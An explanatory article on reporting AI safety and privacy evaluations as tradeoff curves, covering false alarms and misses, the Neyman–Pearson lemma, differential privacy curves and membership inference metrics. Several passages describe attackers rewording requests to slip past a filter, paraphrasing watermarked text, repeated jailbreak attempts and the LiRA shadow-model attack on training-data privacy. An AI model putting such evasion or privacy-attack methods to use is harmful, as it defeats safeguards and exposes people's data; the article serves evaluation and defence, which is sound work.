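# Reporting AI safety evaluations as attacker tradeoff curves instead of single scores

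## What do false alarms, misses and tradeoff curves mean?

An AI safety evaluation measures how an AI system behaves under misuse or attack, or how well its safeguards hold up. The result is usually reported as one number. For a chatbot, this may be the share of attacks that got a harmful answer, and for a filter, the share of harmful requests it caught. Researchers who study what a model leaks about its training data report privacy parameters. Many of these figures come from a test that can make two kinds of error. It can flag something harmless, which is a false alarm, or let something harmful through, which is a miss. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. A tradeoff curve can show the rate of one error at every rate of the other, which a single number cannot do. Statisticians worked out the mathematics in the 1930s, and data privacy researchers have since stated guarantees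 as tradeoff curves.

### Two errors and one threshold

Take a filter that reads the requests people send to a chatbot and has to pick out the attacks. For each request it decides between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the request is harmless; the alternative, H₁, is that it is an attack. If the filter flags a harmless request, that is a false positive, or false alarm. If it lets an attack pass, that is a false negative, or miss. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that the filter flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks that it misses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that it catches, so TPR = 1 − FNR. (Statisticians write of type I and type II errors, which are the same false alarms and misses.)

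Mathematics cannot determine which error is worse. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges should have to agree before a court convicts. They wrote that whether it is more serious to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends on such things as the punishment and the danger from released criminals. Theory can show how to control the two risks and keep them small, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

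The investigator sets that balance by choosing a threshold. Suppose the filter gives every request a score. Scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and scores for attacks follow N(2,1). The two curves overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. A threshold of 1, halfway between the means, flags 16% of harmless requests and misses 16% of attacks. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold to 2.33, which flags only 1% of harmless requests but misses 63% of attacks.

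Each threshold gives one pair of error rates, the operating point. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give a formula that covers all of them. With a gap of 2 between the means it is

FNR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − 2),

where Φ(x) is the share of an N(0,1) population that scores below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the same function run backwards. The inner term, Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR), is the threshold that leaves exactly the chosen share of harmless requests above it. Attacks score 2 higher on average, so subtracting 2 and applying Φ gives the share of attacks that fall below the threshold.

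The tradeoff curve plots FNR against FPR. Machine-learning papers more often plot TPR against FPR, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the same curve turned upside down. On the ROC plot, a perfect detector reaches the top left corner, and one that guesses at random stays on the diagonal.

Many papers then summarize the ROC curve by the area under it, the AUC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC is the average TPR over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless request. The example filter has a high AUC of Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, but it catches only 76% of attacks at an FPR of 10%, 37% at 1%, and 4% at 0.01%. Most of the area comes from false positive rates that no operator of a busy chatbot would accept. Dong and colleagues, writing about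 privacy, quote the statistician Susan Holmes's warning against "premature summarization" in statistics.

### The fewest misses at a given false alarm rate

A cleverer rule than a plain threshold might seem to promise more from the same scores. Neyman and Pearson found out what the best possible rule is. For a case x, let p₀(x) be its probability under H₀ (or its probability density, if scores are continuous), and let p₁(x) be the same under H₁. The likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) is then how many times more probable x is under H₁ than under H₀. Among all tests with a given false positive rate α, the fewest misses belong to the test that

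flags x when p₁(x)/p₀(x) > k,

with k set so that the false positive rate comes out at α. If many cases sit exactly at k, the test flags some of them at random to hit α. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, it often goes by the name of the fundamental lemma of mathematical statistics.

The proof compares the likelihood-ratio test with any other test that has the same false positive rate, α. Because the rates are equal, the cases that only the ratio test flags have the same total probability under H₀ as the cases that only the other test flags. But each case that only the ratio test flags is at least k times as probable under H₁ as under H₀, while each case that only the other test flags is at most k times as probable. The ratio test therefore catches at least as many attacks. To catch the most attacks at a given α, a test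 should flag the cases that yield the most attacks per false alarm.

In the example, the ratio is e^(2x − 2), which rises with the score x. Flagging high ratios is therefore the same as flagging high scores, and no test based on these scores can have a true positive rate above 37% at a 1% false positive rate. A poorly chosen score raises the miss rate. Neyman and Pearson worked through a case with five measurements from a population whose mean is known, where the task is to detect that the spread is larger than supposed. At a 1% false positive rate, with the true standard deviation twice the supposed one, the best test misses 42% of the time. A test that uses the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the known mean, misses 49% of the time.

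Dong and colleagues build this optimum into their definition of the tradeoff function. If P is the distribution under H₀ and Q the distribution under H₁, then

T(P, Q)(α) = inf { β_φ : α_φ ≤ α },

where φ ranges over all possible tests, and α_φ and β_φ are the false positive and false negative rates of φ. In words, it is the lowest FNR that any test can reach at each FPR. The higher the curve, the harder P and Q are to tell apart. It never rises above the line FNR = 1 − FPR, because blind guessing already gets that far. It also never bulges upward between two of its points, for a reason that Brown and Tang (2026), in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretation of DP*, give for the ROC curve: a tester who has two tests can toss a weighted coin to choose between them, and so reach any point on the straight line that joins their operating points.

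All this assumes that both distributions are known exactly, but nobody knows them for real requests to a chatbot. A laboratory that measures its filter gets only that filter's curve, and a better test might have a curve well below it. The lemma also deals with only one alternative at a time. Neyman and Pearson showed that, in the bell-curve case, a simple threshold is the best test against every alternative with a higher mean. If the mean might be higher or lower, no single test is best against all of them. This is a problem in security, where the attacker picks the alternative.

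### What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

None of these rates depends on how common attacks are, since the FPR counts only harmless cases and the TPR only attacks. The person who has to look into the alarms wants to know something else, namely what share of the flagged cases really are attacks. That share is the precision. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks. With π for the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

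precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Let 1 request in 1,000 be an attack. Then 100,000 requests include 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless requests. At a 1% false positive rate the example filter flags 999 of the harmless requests and catches 37 of the attacks, so about 3.6% of its 1,036 alarms are real. Other thresholds give other counts:

| FPR | Attacks caught (of 100) | Attacks missed | False alarms (of 99,900) | Precision |
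|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76 | 24 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 37 | 63 | 999 | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 14 | 86 | 100 | 12% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 96 | 10 | 30% |

Even in the last row most alarms are false, and by then 96 of the 100 attacks get through.

The same problem arises in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector caught only 70% of the intrusive records, 58% of its alarms would still be real at the 1 in 100,000 rate. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system, because staff who keep getting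 them learn to ignore the alarm.

### Who runs the test

The operator of a filter wants a low tradeoff curve, but in data privacy the defender wants a high one, because the attacker runs the test. The attacker sees what an algorithm has released, such as a published average or a trained model, and tries to work out whether a certain person's record was in the data. The eScience Center's *Empirically evaluating privacy in machine learning II* (2025) describes an attacker who turns the release into a score and picks a threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the people who were in the data but also wrongly names more of those who were not. The defender wants to keep the attacker close to blind guessing. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's record can change what an algorithm releases. In f-DP, the version that Dong and colleagues introduced, the guarantee is itself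 a tradeoff curve that no attacker can beat.

The example's result, catching 37% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, is poor for a filter, but the same rates would be very good for a privacy attacker. The attacker could correctly name 37% of the people in a medical dataset while wrongly naming only 1% of those outside it.

Unlearning has the same structure. It means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, imagine an adversary who must decide whether a model came from retraining without the deleted data (H₀) or from the unlearning procedure (H₁). They reason that if the adversary can tell, the model has kept some trace of the data. They certify a procedure when the adversary's tradeoff curve stays on or above a chosen curve at every false positive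 rate, for all but a small fraction of the datasets that might have come up.

A test can detect differences between models that have nothing to do with the deleted data. The test in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) also distinguished the retrained model from models that had never seen the deleted data, and whose training differed only in using another batch size or half as many steps.

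Defenders run watermark detectors, filters and monitors. (A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in AI-generated text or images; a monitor watches what an AI system does and flags suspicious behavior.) They want few false alarms and misses, while attackers try to cause more of both, for instance by paraphrasing a watermarked text. Suppose attackers learn to word their requests so that the average score drops from 2 to 1. At a 1% false positive rate, the example filter now catches 9% of attacks instead of 37%, and its AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76, even though the threshold and the scores of harmless requests haven't changed. The tradeoff curve therefore describes how a detector performs against a particular set of attacks, and it is a poor guide to what stronger attackers could do. Axelsson expected that as more people installed intrusion detectors, more attacks would aim to evade them.

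Repeated jailbreaking also produces a curve, but it doesn't show a tradeoff between two errors. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual measure, the attack success rate (ASR), as the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. Because an attacker can keep trying, the ASR can be plotted against the number of attempts, computation or another measure of effort to give an effort curve. This is easy to confuse with an ROC curve because both rise from left to right, but an effort curve has no false positive rate on its horizontal axis and no threshold to adjust, and every case on it is an attack. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1%, the chance of at least one success in N attempts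 is 1 − 0.99^N, which rises from 10% after 10 attempts to 63% after 100 with only more effort from the attacker.

The success rate at one attempt does not determine the rest of the effort curve. Suppose that 1% of harmful goals succeed every time and the others never do. The success rate is then 1% at one attempt and still 1% after 100. Chouldechova and colleagues saw signs of such differences between goals in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. As they raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its answers more random, the average success rate at one attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, while the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. The hypothesis test here is the judge's decision about whether an attempt succeeded, which can be a false alarm (counting a failure as a success) or a miss (overlooking a real success). These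 errors distort the height of the effort curve, but the curve does not plot them.

Evaluators could draw a curve in each of these cases. A curve would require more data than a single number, especially at very low false positive rates, and readers would need to know which kind of curve it was and whether high or low values were good. Evaluators therefore have to decide which of these results to report as curves.

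## How does differential privacy state a guarantee as a curve?

A hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. Someone who already knows every patient's diagnosis but one could subtract to learn the last. If the hospital adds random noise to the count, subtraction no longer reveals that diagnosis with certainty, though it may still give a hint. Differential privacy limits how strong that hint can be. Cryptographers proposed it in 2006, and as Su recounts in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024), Google, Apple and Microsoft have adopted it, as did the US Census Bureau for the 2020 census. Its usual form has two parameters, ε and δ, which a newer form replaces with a tradeoff curve.

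### One record, in or out

Let M be the algorithm, here "count the patients and add noise", and let S and S′ be neighboring datasets, meaning that they differ in one person's record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, or (ε, δ)-DP, if for all neighboring datasets and every set E of possible outputs

P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

When δ = 0, which is called pure differential privacy, one person's record can make an output at most e^ε times as likely. That is about 1.1 times at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 times at ε = 1. A positive δ allows rare outputs to break this limit. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) points out that an algorithm that publishes one of n records at random has δ = 1/n. Practitioners therefore usually keep δ far below 1/n.

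The attacker sees the output and tests H₀, that the person's record was not in the data, against H₁, that it was. The error rates are now probabilities over the noise in the algorithm M, with both datasets held fixed. The attacker says "in" with probability FPR when M ran without the record, and with probability TPR when M ran with it.

The definition limits these rates directly. Let E be the set of outputs on which the attacker says "in". Then

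TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped. Applied that way to the outputs on which the attacker says "out", it gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ.

Write α for the FPR and solve both lines for the FNR, which cannot be negative. The attacker's FNR is then at least

f_{ε,δ}(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^−ε·(1 − δ − α)}.

An (ε, δ) guarantee is a tradeoff curve made of straight line segments. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker with a 5% false positive rate can have a true positive rate of at most e × 5%, or about 13.6%.

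A survey technique called randomized response reaches this cap. Each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, and otherwise lies. An attacker who believes every "yes" has a TPR of 73% and an FPR of 27%. Believing only a random 18.6% of the "yes" answers lowers the FPR to 5% and the TPR to 13.6%. For δ above 0, Brown and Tang describe a leaky version, which with probability δ reveals the true answer and marks it as true. An attacker who believes only the "yes" answers marked as true then has a TPR of δ and an FPR of 0.

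The link to hypothesis testing came from statisticians. In *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, Wasserman and Zhou (2008) proved that under pure differential privacy no test has a TPR above e^ε times its FPR. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) extended the result to δ above 0 and proved the converse, that an algorithm is (ε, δ)-DP if every possible attacker obeys the two inequalities for all neighboring datasets. The definition and the curve f_{ε,δ} therefore state the same guarantee. Dong and colleagues then allowed curves of other shapes, and in their *Rejoinder* (2021) to comments on that work they credited Wasserman and Zhou with the starting point.

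### Letting the guarantee take any shape

Few algorithms have a true tradeoff curve made of a few straight lines. With f-DP, an analyst can use a curve that fits better. With T(P, Q) again the lowest FNR that any test can reach at each FPR, an algorithm M is f-DP if

T(M(S), M(S′)) ≥ f

at every α and for all neighboring datasets S and S′. Here M(S) stands for the distribution of the output. The curve f has to lie on or below the curve of every neighboring pair, including the pair whose differing record is the most unusual and the hardest to hide.

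An analyst can choose f from a wide range. Dong and colleagues prove that a function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] is a tradeoff curve for some pair of distributions exactly when it is convex and continuous, never increases, and never exceeds 1 − α. The line 1 − α itself is perfect privacy. Su cites a result by Awan and Vadhan that for any symmetric curve short of perfect privacy there is a noise distribution that uses it up exactly. (Symmetric here means that swapping the two error rates leaves the curve unchanged. The restriction costs nothing, because the two datasets can trade places.)

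One family of curves is far more common than the rest. Suppose the hospital adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to its count. One person changes the count by at most 1, so the attacker has to tell apart two bell curves whose centers are at most 1 apart. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is at most μ = 1/σ. The tradeoff curve for a gap of exactly μ is

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

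and an algorithm whose attackers can do no better than this is μ-GDP, short for Gaussian differential privacy. The formula is the one for the example filter, which had a gap of 2. For other statistics, the noise needs a standard deviation of Δ/μ, where Δ is the most that one record can change the statistic.

The table shows the highest TPR that three guarantees leave open to an attacker.

| FPR | ε = 1, δ = 0 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 |
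|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.48% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 12.6% | 26% |
| 10% | 27% | 22% | 39% |
| 50% | 82% | 69% | 84% |

At a 5% false positive rate, μ = 1 allows an attacker almost twice the true positive rate that ε = 1 does, so the two parameters are not on the same scale. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. They consider μ = 3 basically not private, since an attacker can hold both error rates at 7%.

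The columns also differ at low false positive rates. Under ε = 1, the TPR is never more than 2.7 times the FPR. Under μ = 1, it is 5 times the FPR when the FPR is 5%, 9 times at 1% and 18 times at 0.1%, and the ratio grows without limit as the FPR falls. Bell-curve noise therefore doesn't satisfy pure differential privacy for any ε, which, according to Su, led researchers to introduce δ.

With δ above 0, many pairs describe the same noise. Dong and colleagues show that an algorithm is μ-GDP exactly when it satisfies (ε, δ)-DP for every ε ≥ 0 with

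δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For μ = 1, this gives a δ of 0.127 at ε = 1, 0.021 at ε = 2, 0.0015 at ε = 3 and 0.00005 at ε = 4. Each (ε, δ) pair defines two straight lines that touch the curve from below. The pairs for all ε ≥ 0 together determine the whole curve, but a single pair leaves a gap between its lines and the curve.

### Why the curve is the complete description

An attacker may process an output in any way before testing it, such as rounding it, combining it with public records or training a model on it. None of this can push the attacker's errors below the curve, because a test on the processed output is also a test on the original output, with the processing as its first step, and the curve already covers every test on the original. This post-processing property also lets honest users publish any analysis of a private release without weakening the privacy guarantee.

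The converse is less obvious, and it comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who proved it around 1950. Take one release with output distributions P and Q, depending on whether the record was in the data, and another release with distributions P′ and Q′. Blackwell's theorem implies that these two statements are equivalent:

- T(P, Q) ≤ T(P′, Q′) at every FPR.
- A single randomized procedure turns P into P′ and Q into Q′.

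The same procedure has to work whether or not the record was in the data. In the hospital's case, it is easy to find. Noise with standard deviation 1 gives μ = 1, and noise with standard deviation 2 gives μ = 0.5, a higher curve. Someone who holds the less noisy count can add fresh noise with variance 3 and get a number distributed exactly like the noisier count, because 1 + 3 = 2². Blackwell's theorem guarantees that such a procedure exists even when it isn't obvious. For ε = 1, Brown and Tang plot the curve for Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, and find that it lets attackers do no better than randomized response does at any FPR. By the theorem, a single randomized yes or no can therefore be turned into a decimal number with exactly the right Laplace distribution.

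So if one release has a higher curve than another, any attack on it works at least as well on the other. The attacker can convert the output with the lower curve into the equivalent of output from the higher-curve release, then run the attack on the result. This holds whatever the attack is for, whether the attacker is a blackmailer who needs to be nearly certain or an advertiser who is happy with slightly better odds.

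Su uses this to prove a theorem about privacy definitions. It assumes that a definition measures how far apart M's two output distributions are, and that processing the output can never increase that distance. If two pairs of distributions have the same tradeoff curve, then by Blackwell's theorem each pair can be turned into the other by processing, so their distances must be equal. The measure can therefore depend on the distributions only through the curve, and ε, μ and every other privacy parameter of this kind is a summary of it. The theorem doesn't cover notions of privacy that are unrelated to telling neighboring datasets apart.

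Some summaries rank releases wrongly. Rényi divergences are a family of distances between distributions that engineers often use to track privacy during training. Bell-curve noise with μ = 1 leaks at least as much as randomized response with ε = 1 by every Rényi divergence. But at an FPR of 27%, an attacker can reach a TPR of 73% against randomized response and at most 65% against the bell-curve noise. Su uses this kind of example to show that even the whole family of Rényi divergences can miss information in the tradeoff curve. The full collection of (ε, δ) pairs keeps all of that information, and *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) proves that these pairs rank releases exactly as the tradeoff curves do.

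Two releases can't always be ranked by how well they protect people, because their curves can cross. In the table, ε = 1 is stricter than μ = 0.5 at a 1% FPR but looser at 10%, so the better guarantee depends on the false positive rate the attacker can tolerate.

### What many releases add up to

The hospital will probably publish more than one figure, and training a machine-learning model amounts to thousands of small releases from the same data. Guarantees therefore need a composition rule for calculating how the protection weakens as outputs accumulate.

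Suppose the hospital publishes the same count twice, each time with fresh noise at μ = 1. The attacker adds the two numbers. The person's record shifts the sum by 2, but the standard deviation of the noise grows only to √2, so the gap is 2/√2 = 1.41. No test does better, since the likelihood ratio depends on the two numbers only through their sum. With unequal releases the attacker gives each a weight equal to its μ, and the general rule is

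μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₙ²).

In the example, the attacker's best TPR at a 5% FPR rises from 26% to 41%. Ten releases at μ = 1 would raise it to 94%, while a hundred releases at μ = 0.1 give a total μ of only 1. Privacy loss grows faster when several people share a secret. Another theorem of Dong and colleagues shows that a μ-GDP release guarantees a group of k people only kμ-GDP. At μ = 0.5, the curve for a family of four is therefore the one for μ = 2, which allows an attacker testing whether the family is in the data a TPR of up to 64% at a 5% FPR.

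For curves in general, the combined guarantee of an f-DP release and a g-DP release is

f ⊗ g = T(P × P′, Q × Q′),

where f = T(P, Q) and g = T(P′, Q′). The attacker now gets one independent draw from each. Dong and colleagues prove that this curve holds even if the second analysis depends on the first output, and that no better curve is possible in general.

Pairs of ε and δ are harder to combine. Adding them up gives a valid but loose bound. For example, two releases at ε = 1 give ε = 2, which would let an attacker reach a TPR of 89% at a 20% FPR. Kairouz and colleagues found the exact bound using the leaky version of randomized response. It has the lowest curve that (ε, δ)-DP permits, so by Blackwell's theorem its output can be used to simulate that of any other (ε, δ)-DP algorithm, and the worst case for k releases is k rounds of it. For two releases at ε = 1, the combined curve is the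 higher at each point of the curves for (2, 0) and (0, 0.46), so no single pair describes it. It caps the TPR at 66% at a 20% FPR. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) derives the exact result when each release satisfies two pairs at once, and uses it to bound the composition of an arbitrary curve from above and below.

As the number of releases grows, the combined curve often becomes simple again. The attacker's evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the logarithms from separate releases add up. A sum of many small random terms tends toward a bell curve, so the combined tradeoff curve tends toward G_μ for some μ. Dong and colleagues prove this as a central limit theorem for privacy. In one of their examples, ten releases with ε = 0.32 each produce a curve that is everywhere within 0.013 of the one for μ = 1. The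 best single (ε, δ) pair with δ = 0.001 has ε = 2.89. That pair alone would allow a TPR of 90% at a 5% FPR, but the true TPR is about 26%.

The theorem applies only if each release contributes a little. Pandey, Maleki and Kulkarni (2025), in *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I*, describe all the limits that can arise from many nearly private releases. Some are not Gaussian, including a Poisson limit that they consider relevant for counts and network data. An algorithm with many steps therefore does not necessarily have a small μ.

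The standard method for training a neural network with differential privacy, DP-SGD, shows the rule at work. At each step it draws a random batch of training examples, limits how far any one of them can move the model, and adds bell-curve noise. An example outside the batch has perfect privacy in that step. Su gives the approximate total as

μ ≈ p · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

where p is the share of the data in each batch, T the number of steps and σ the noise level. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, examine an image classifier with p = 0.33, T = 2,000 and σ = 9.4. The formula gives μ ≈ 1.57, and so a TPR of at most about 62% at a 10% FPR. Their own numerical calculation, which doesn't rely on the limit theorem, gives 61%.

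However, Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) warn in *f-Differential Privacy Filters* that such approximations are known to understate the privacy loss at realistic batch sizes. To guarantee privacy, a laboratory has to compute a curve that is certain to lie on or below the true one, because a curve that lies above it promises too much. Programs that do this, called accountants, now exist for DP-SGD.

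The more careful calculation can allow more accurate statistics. The US Census Bureau's system for the 2020 census used 72 sets of noisy counts, nine at each of eight geographical levels. Su reports that an analysis with tradeoff curves lowered the proven ε for the national level from 2.63 to 2.32 at the same δ, without changing the published data. For the same stated privacy, the bureau could have added less noise and cut the mean squared error by about 10%.

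The general rule can fail when an analyst chooses the privacy level of each release after seeing the last one and stops when a total budget runs out. With Gaussian guarantees, this is safe as long as the sum of the μ² stays within the budget. Tran and colleagues show that it can be unsafe with other curves. In their counterexample, the analyst has two options for the next step, and their curves cross. Either option would keep the total within the budget if chosen in advance. But if the analyst chooses between them based on the first output, an attacker at certain false positive rates gains more than under either fixed plan. The failure occurs even with the kind of steps that DP-SGD uses.

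### Why it holds against every attacker

An f-DP curve comes from a proof about the algorithm, whereas a filter's curve is measured. The minimum in T covers all possible tests, including ones that nobody could carry out, so more computing power can't help an attacker beat the curve. Knowing the algorithm doesn't help either, because Su's attacker already knows the exact distribution of the output under both hypotheses. In practice, that means knowing the code, the noise level and every record except the one in question. The hospital can therefore publish all its methods and keep only the random draws secret.

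Attackers may also know something about the person beforehand, which changes their starting odds that the person is in the data. Under pure differential privacy, the output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who thought it 50% likely that a patient was in the data can end up at 73% at most, and one who started at 1% ends up below 3%. Under μ = 1, no fixed limit holds for every output, but when the record is in the data, only about 0.6% of runs raise the odds more than twentyfold.

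In this test, the attacker tries only to determine whether a record was in the data. Su argues that limiting success at the test also limits success at identifying someone in an anonymous table, inferring a diagnosis or reconstructing a whole record, because any of these would let the attacker tell one possible dataset from another. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) uses the tradeoff curve to derive bounds of the same form on the success of all three attacks. These bounds are tighter than earlier ones, so a designer can reach the same level of risk with 20% less noise. In one text classification task, this reduction in noise raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

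The guarantee applies to the algorithm as specified, and a programming mistake can void it. Researchers therefore also audit claimed curves by attacking the actual program. The guarantee also doesn't cover what an attacker could have learned without the person's record. If a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer can conclude that a known smoker is at risk, even if that smoker never took part. This isn't a breach under differential privacy, because the study would have reached the same finding without any one participant.

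## What does a single number lose, and when is one number enough?

A full curve is most often summarized by the AUC for detectors and attacks, and by a single (ε, δ) pair for differential privacy. Either summary can misrank two systems for a reader who cares about one part of the curve. But some curves have a shape that a single number fully determines, and the standard way of training neural networks with differential privacy usually produces curves very close to that shape.

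### Two detectors whose curves cross

Take the example filter again and call it detector A. Its scores follow N(0,1) for harmless requests and N(2,1) for attacks. Detector B gives harmless requests the same scores, but its scores for attacks follow a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 3. For two bell curves, the AUC is

AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₀² + s₁²)),

where m₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation for harmless requests, and m₁ and s₁ those for attacks. (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, use the same formula for privacy attacks.) It gives 0.92 for A and 0.83 for B, so a buyer who compared AUCs would choose A. The shares of attacks that the two detectors catch look different:

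| FPR | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 49% |
| 1% | 37% | 59% |
| 6.7% | 69% | 69% |
| 10% | 76% | 72% |
| 50% | 98% | 84% |

The curves cross at a false positive rate (FPR) of 6.7%. Below that, B is better, and its lead grows as the FPR falls. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack and each detector runs at a 0.1% FPR, about 12% of A's alarms and 33% of B's are real attacks.

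The cause is the wide spread of B's attack scores. Half of the attacks score above 3, which harmless requests almost never do, so B catches them with hardly any false alarms. But 16% of the attacks score below 0, lower than the average harmless request, and B can catch those only by flagging more than half of harmless traffic. The AUC counts this failure in full, although no operator would set a threshold that low.

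By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule for B flags very low scores as well as high ones, because a score of −4 is about 65 times as probable for an attack as for a harmless request. Compared with a single threshold, this rule would raise B's AUC to 0.88, still below A's, and its TPR at a 0.1% FPR only from 49% to 50%.

Swapping the AUC for another single number doesn't solve the problem. A data sheet that gave only the TPR at a 0.1% FPR would favor B and give no hint that A is better for an operator who can live with 10% false alarms. Which operator is right depends on what each error costs. (Effort curves can cross too, so that one jailbreak leads after a single attempt and another after a hundred.)

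In *Beyond the Calibration Point*, Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024) call crossings between privacy guarantees "not the exception but the norm". They plot two settings of DP-SGD, the standard private training method, that share the pair ε = 4, δ = 0.08 but differ at other pairs. An engineer can easily produce such a case by enlarging the batches to fill a GPU's memory and then adding noise to restore the original pair. The reported guarantee stays the same, but the protection changes everywhere except at that pair. Kaissis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models with the same pair differed in how well they resisted attacks that reconstruct training records.

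### From average accuracy to low false positive rates

Researchers who test models for leaks of training data have already changed their main metric for this reason. A membership inference attack scores each record and guesses that it was in the training data if the score passes a threshold. Many early papers graded attacks by AUC or by balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half of the test records were in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues against this practice by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same accuracy, but the first exposes some people with certainty, while the second is practically useless.

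Real attacks have the same problem. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and held back another 25,000 as non-members. The simplest attack labels a picture a member if the model's error on it is small, on the assumption that models make smaller errors on pictures they trained on. Its balanced accuracy was about 60%. Yet among the 1% of pictures with the smallest errors, which the attack ranks as the most likely members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the largest errors were all non-members. The attack was good at recognizing non-members, but at an FPR of 0.1% it found no members.

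Their own attack, LiRA (for "likelihood ratio attack"), runs a separate hypothesis test for each record. The attacker trains many "shadow models", half with the record and half without it, and notes the probability p that each one gives to the record's correct label. The values of log(p/(1 − p)) from each half roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker fits a mean and a variance to each half. The attacker then calculates how much more probable the target model's value is under the "with" curve than under the "without" curve. This corrects for pictures that are easy for every model, which the simplest attack wrongly labels as members.

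The table gives results for five of the attacks that Carlini and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Small error means member (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| First shadow-model attack (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Separate threshold for each record (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Confident guesses about outliers only (Long and colleagues) | 53.5% | 2.2% |
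| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Without LiRA, the two columns would rank the attacks in almost opposite orders. The choice of measure also changed which models looked most vulnerable. By AUC, the models with the largest gap between training and test accuracy leaked most. But at low false positive rates, the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than models trained on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, even though the ImageNet models had a bigger gap.

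Carlini and colleagues asked for the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which stretch out the low rates, and suggested also reporting the true positive rate at one low false positive rate as an option. That optional measure has become standard. Jälkö and colleagues describe it as widely adopted, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) calls it the usual way to assess attacks, but warns that a reasonable estimate can require training an impractical number of models.

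*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) still uses AUC to summarize LiRA's limited success, reporting a value below 0.7 on language models with up to a billion parameters. But attacks with the same AUC can pose very different dangers. If members' and non-members' scores form two bell curves of equal width, an attack with an AUC of 0.7 finds 0.9% of members at a 0.1% FPR. An attack that identifies 40% of members with certainty and guesses randomly on all other records also has an AUC of 0.7.

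Crossings like the one between A and B also occur in measured data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on CIFAR-10. One uses a single threshold for all pictures. The other is "offline" LiRA, a version that needs less computation and whose shadow models are never trained on the target record. The single-threshold attack had the higher AUC, 60% against 56%, but at a 0.1% FPR it found 0.1% of the members, no better than chance, while offline LiRA found 3.3%.

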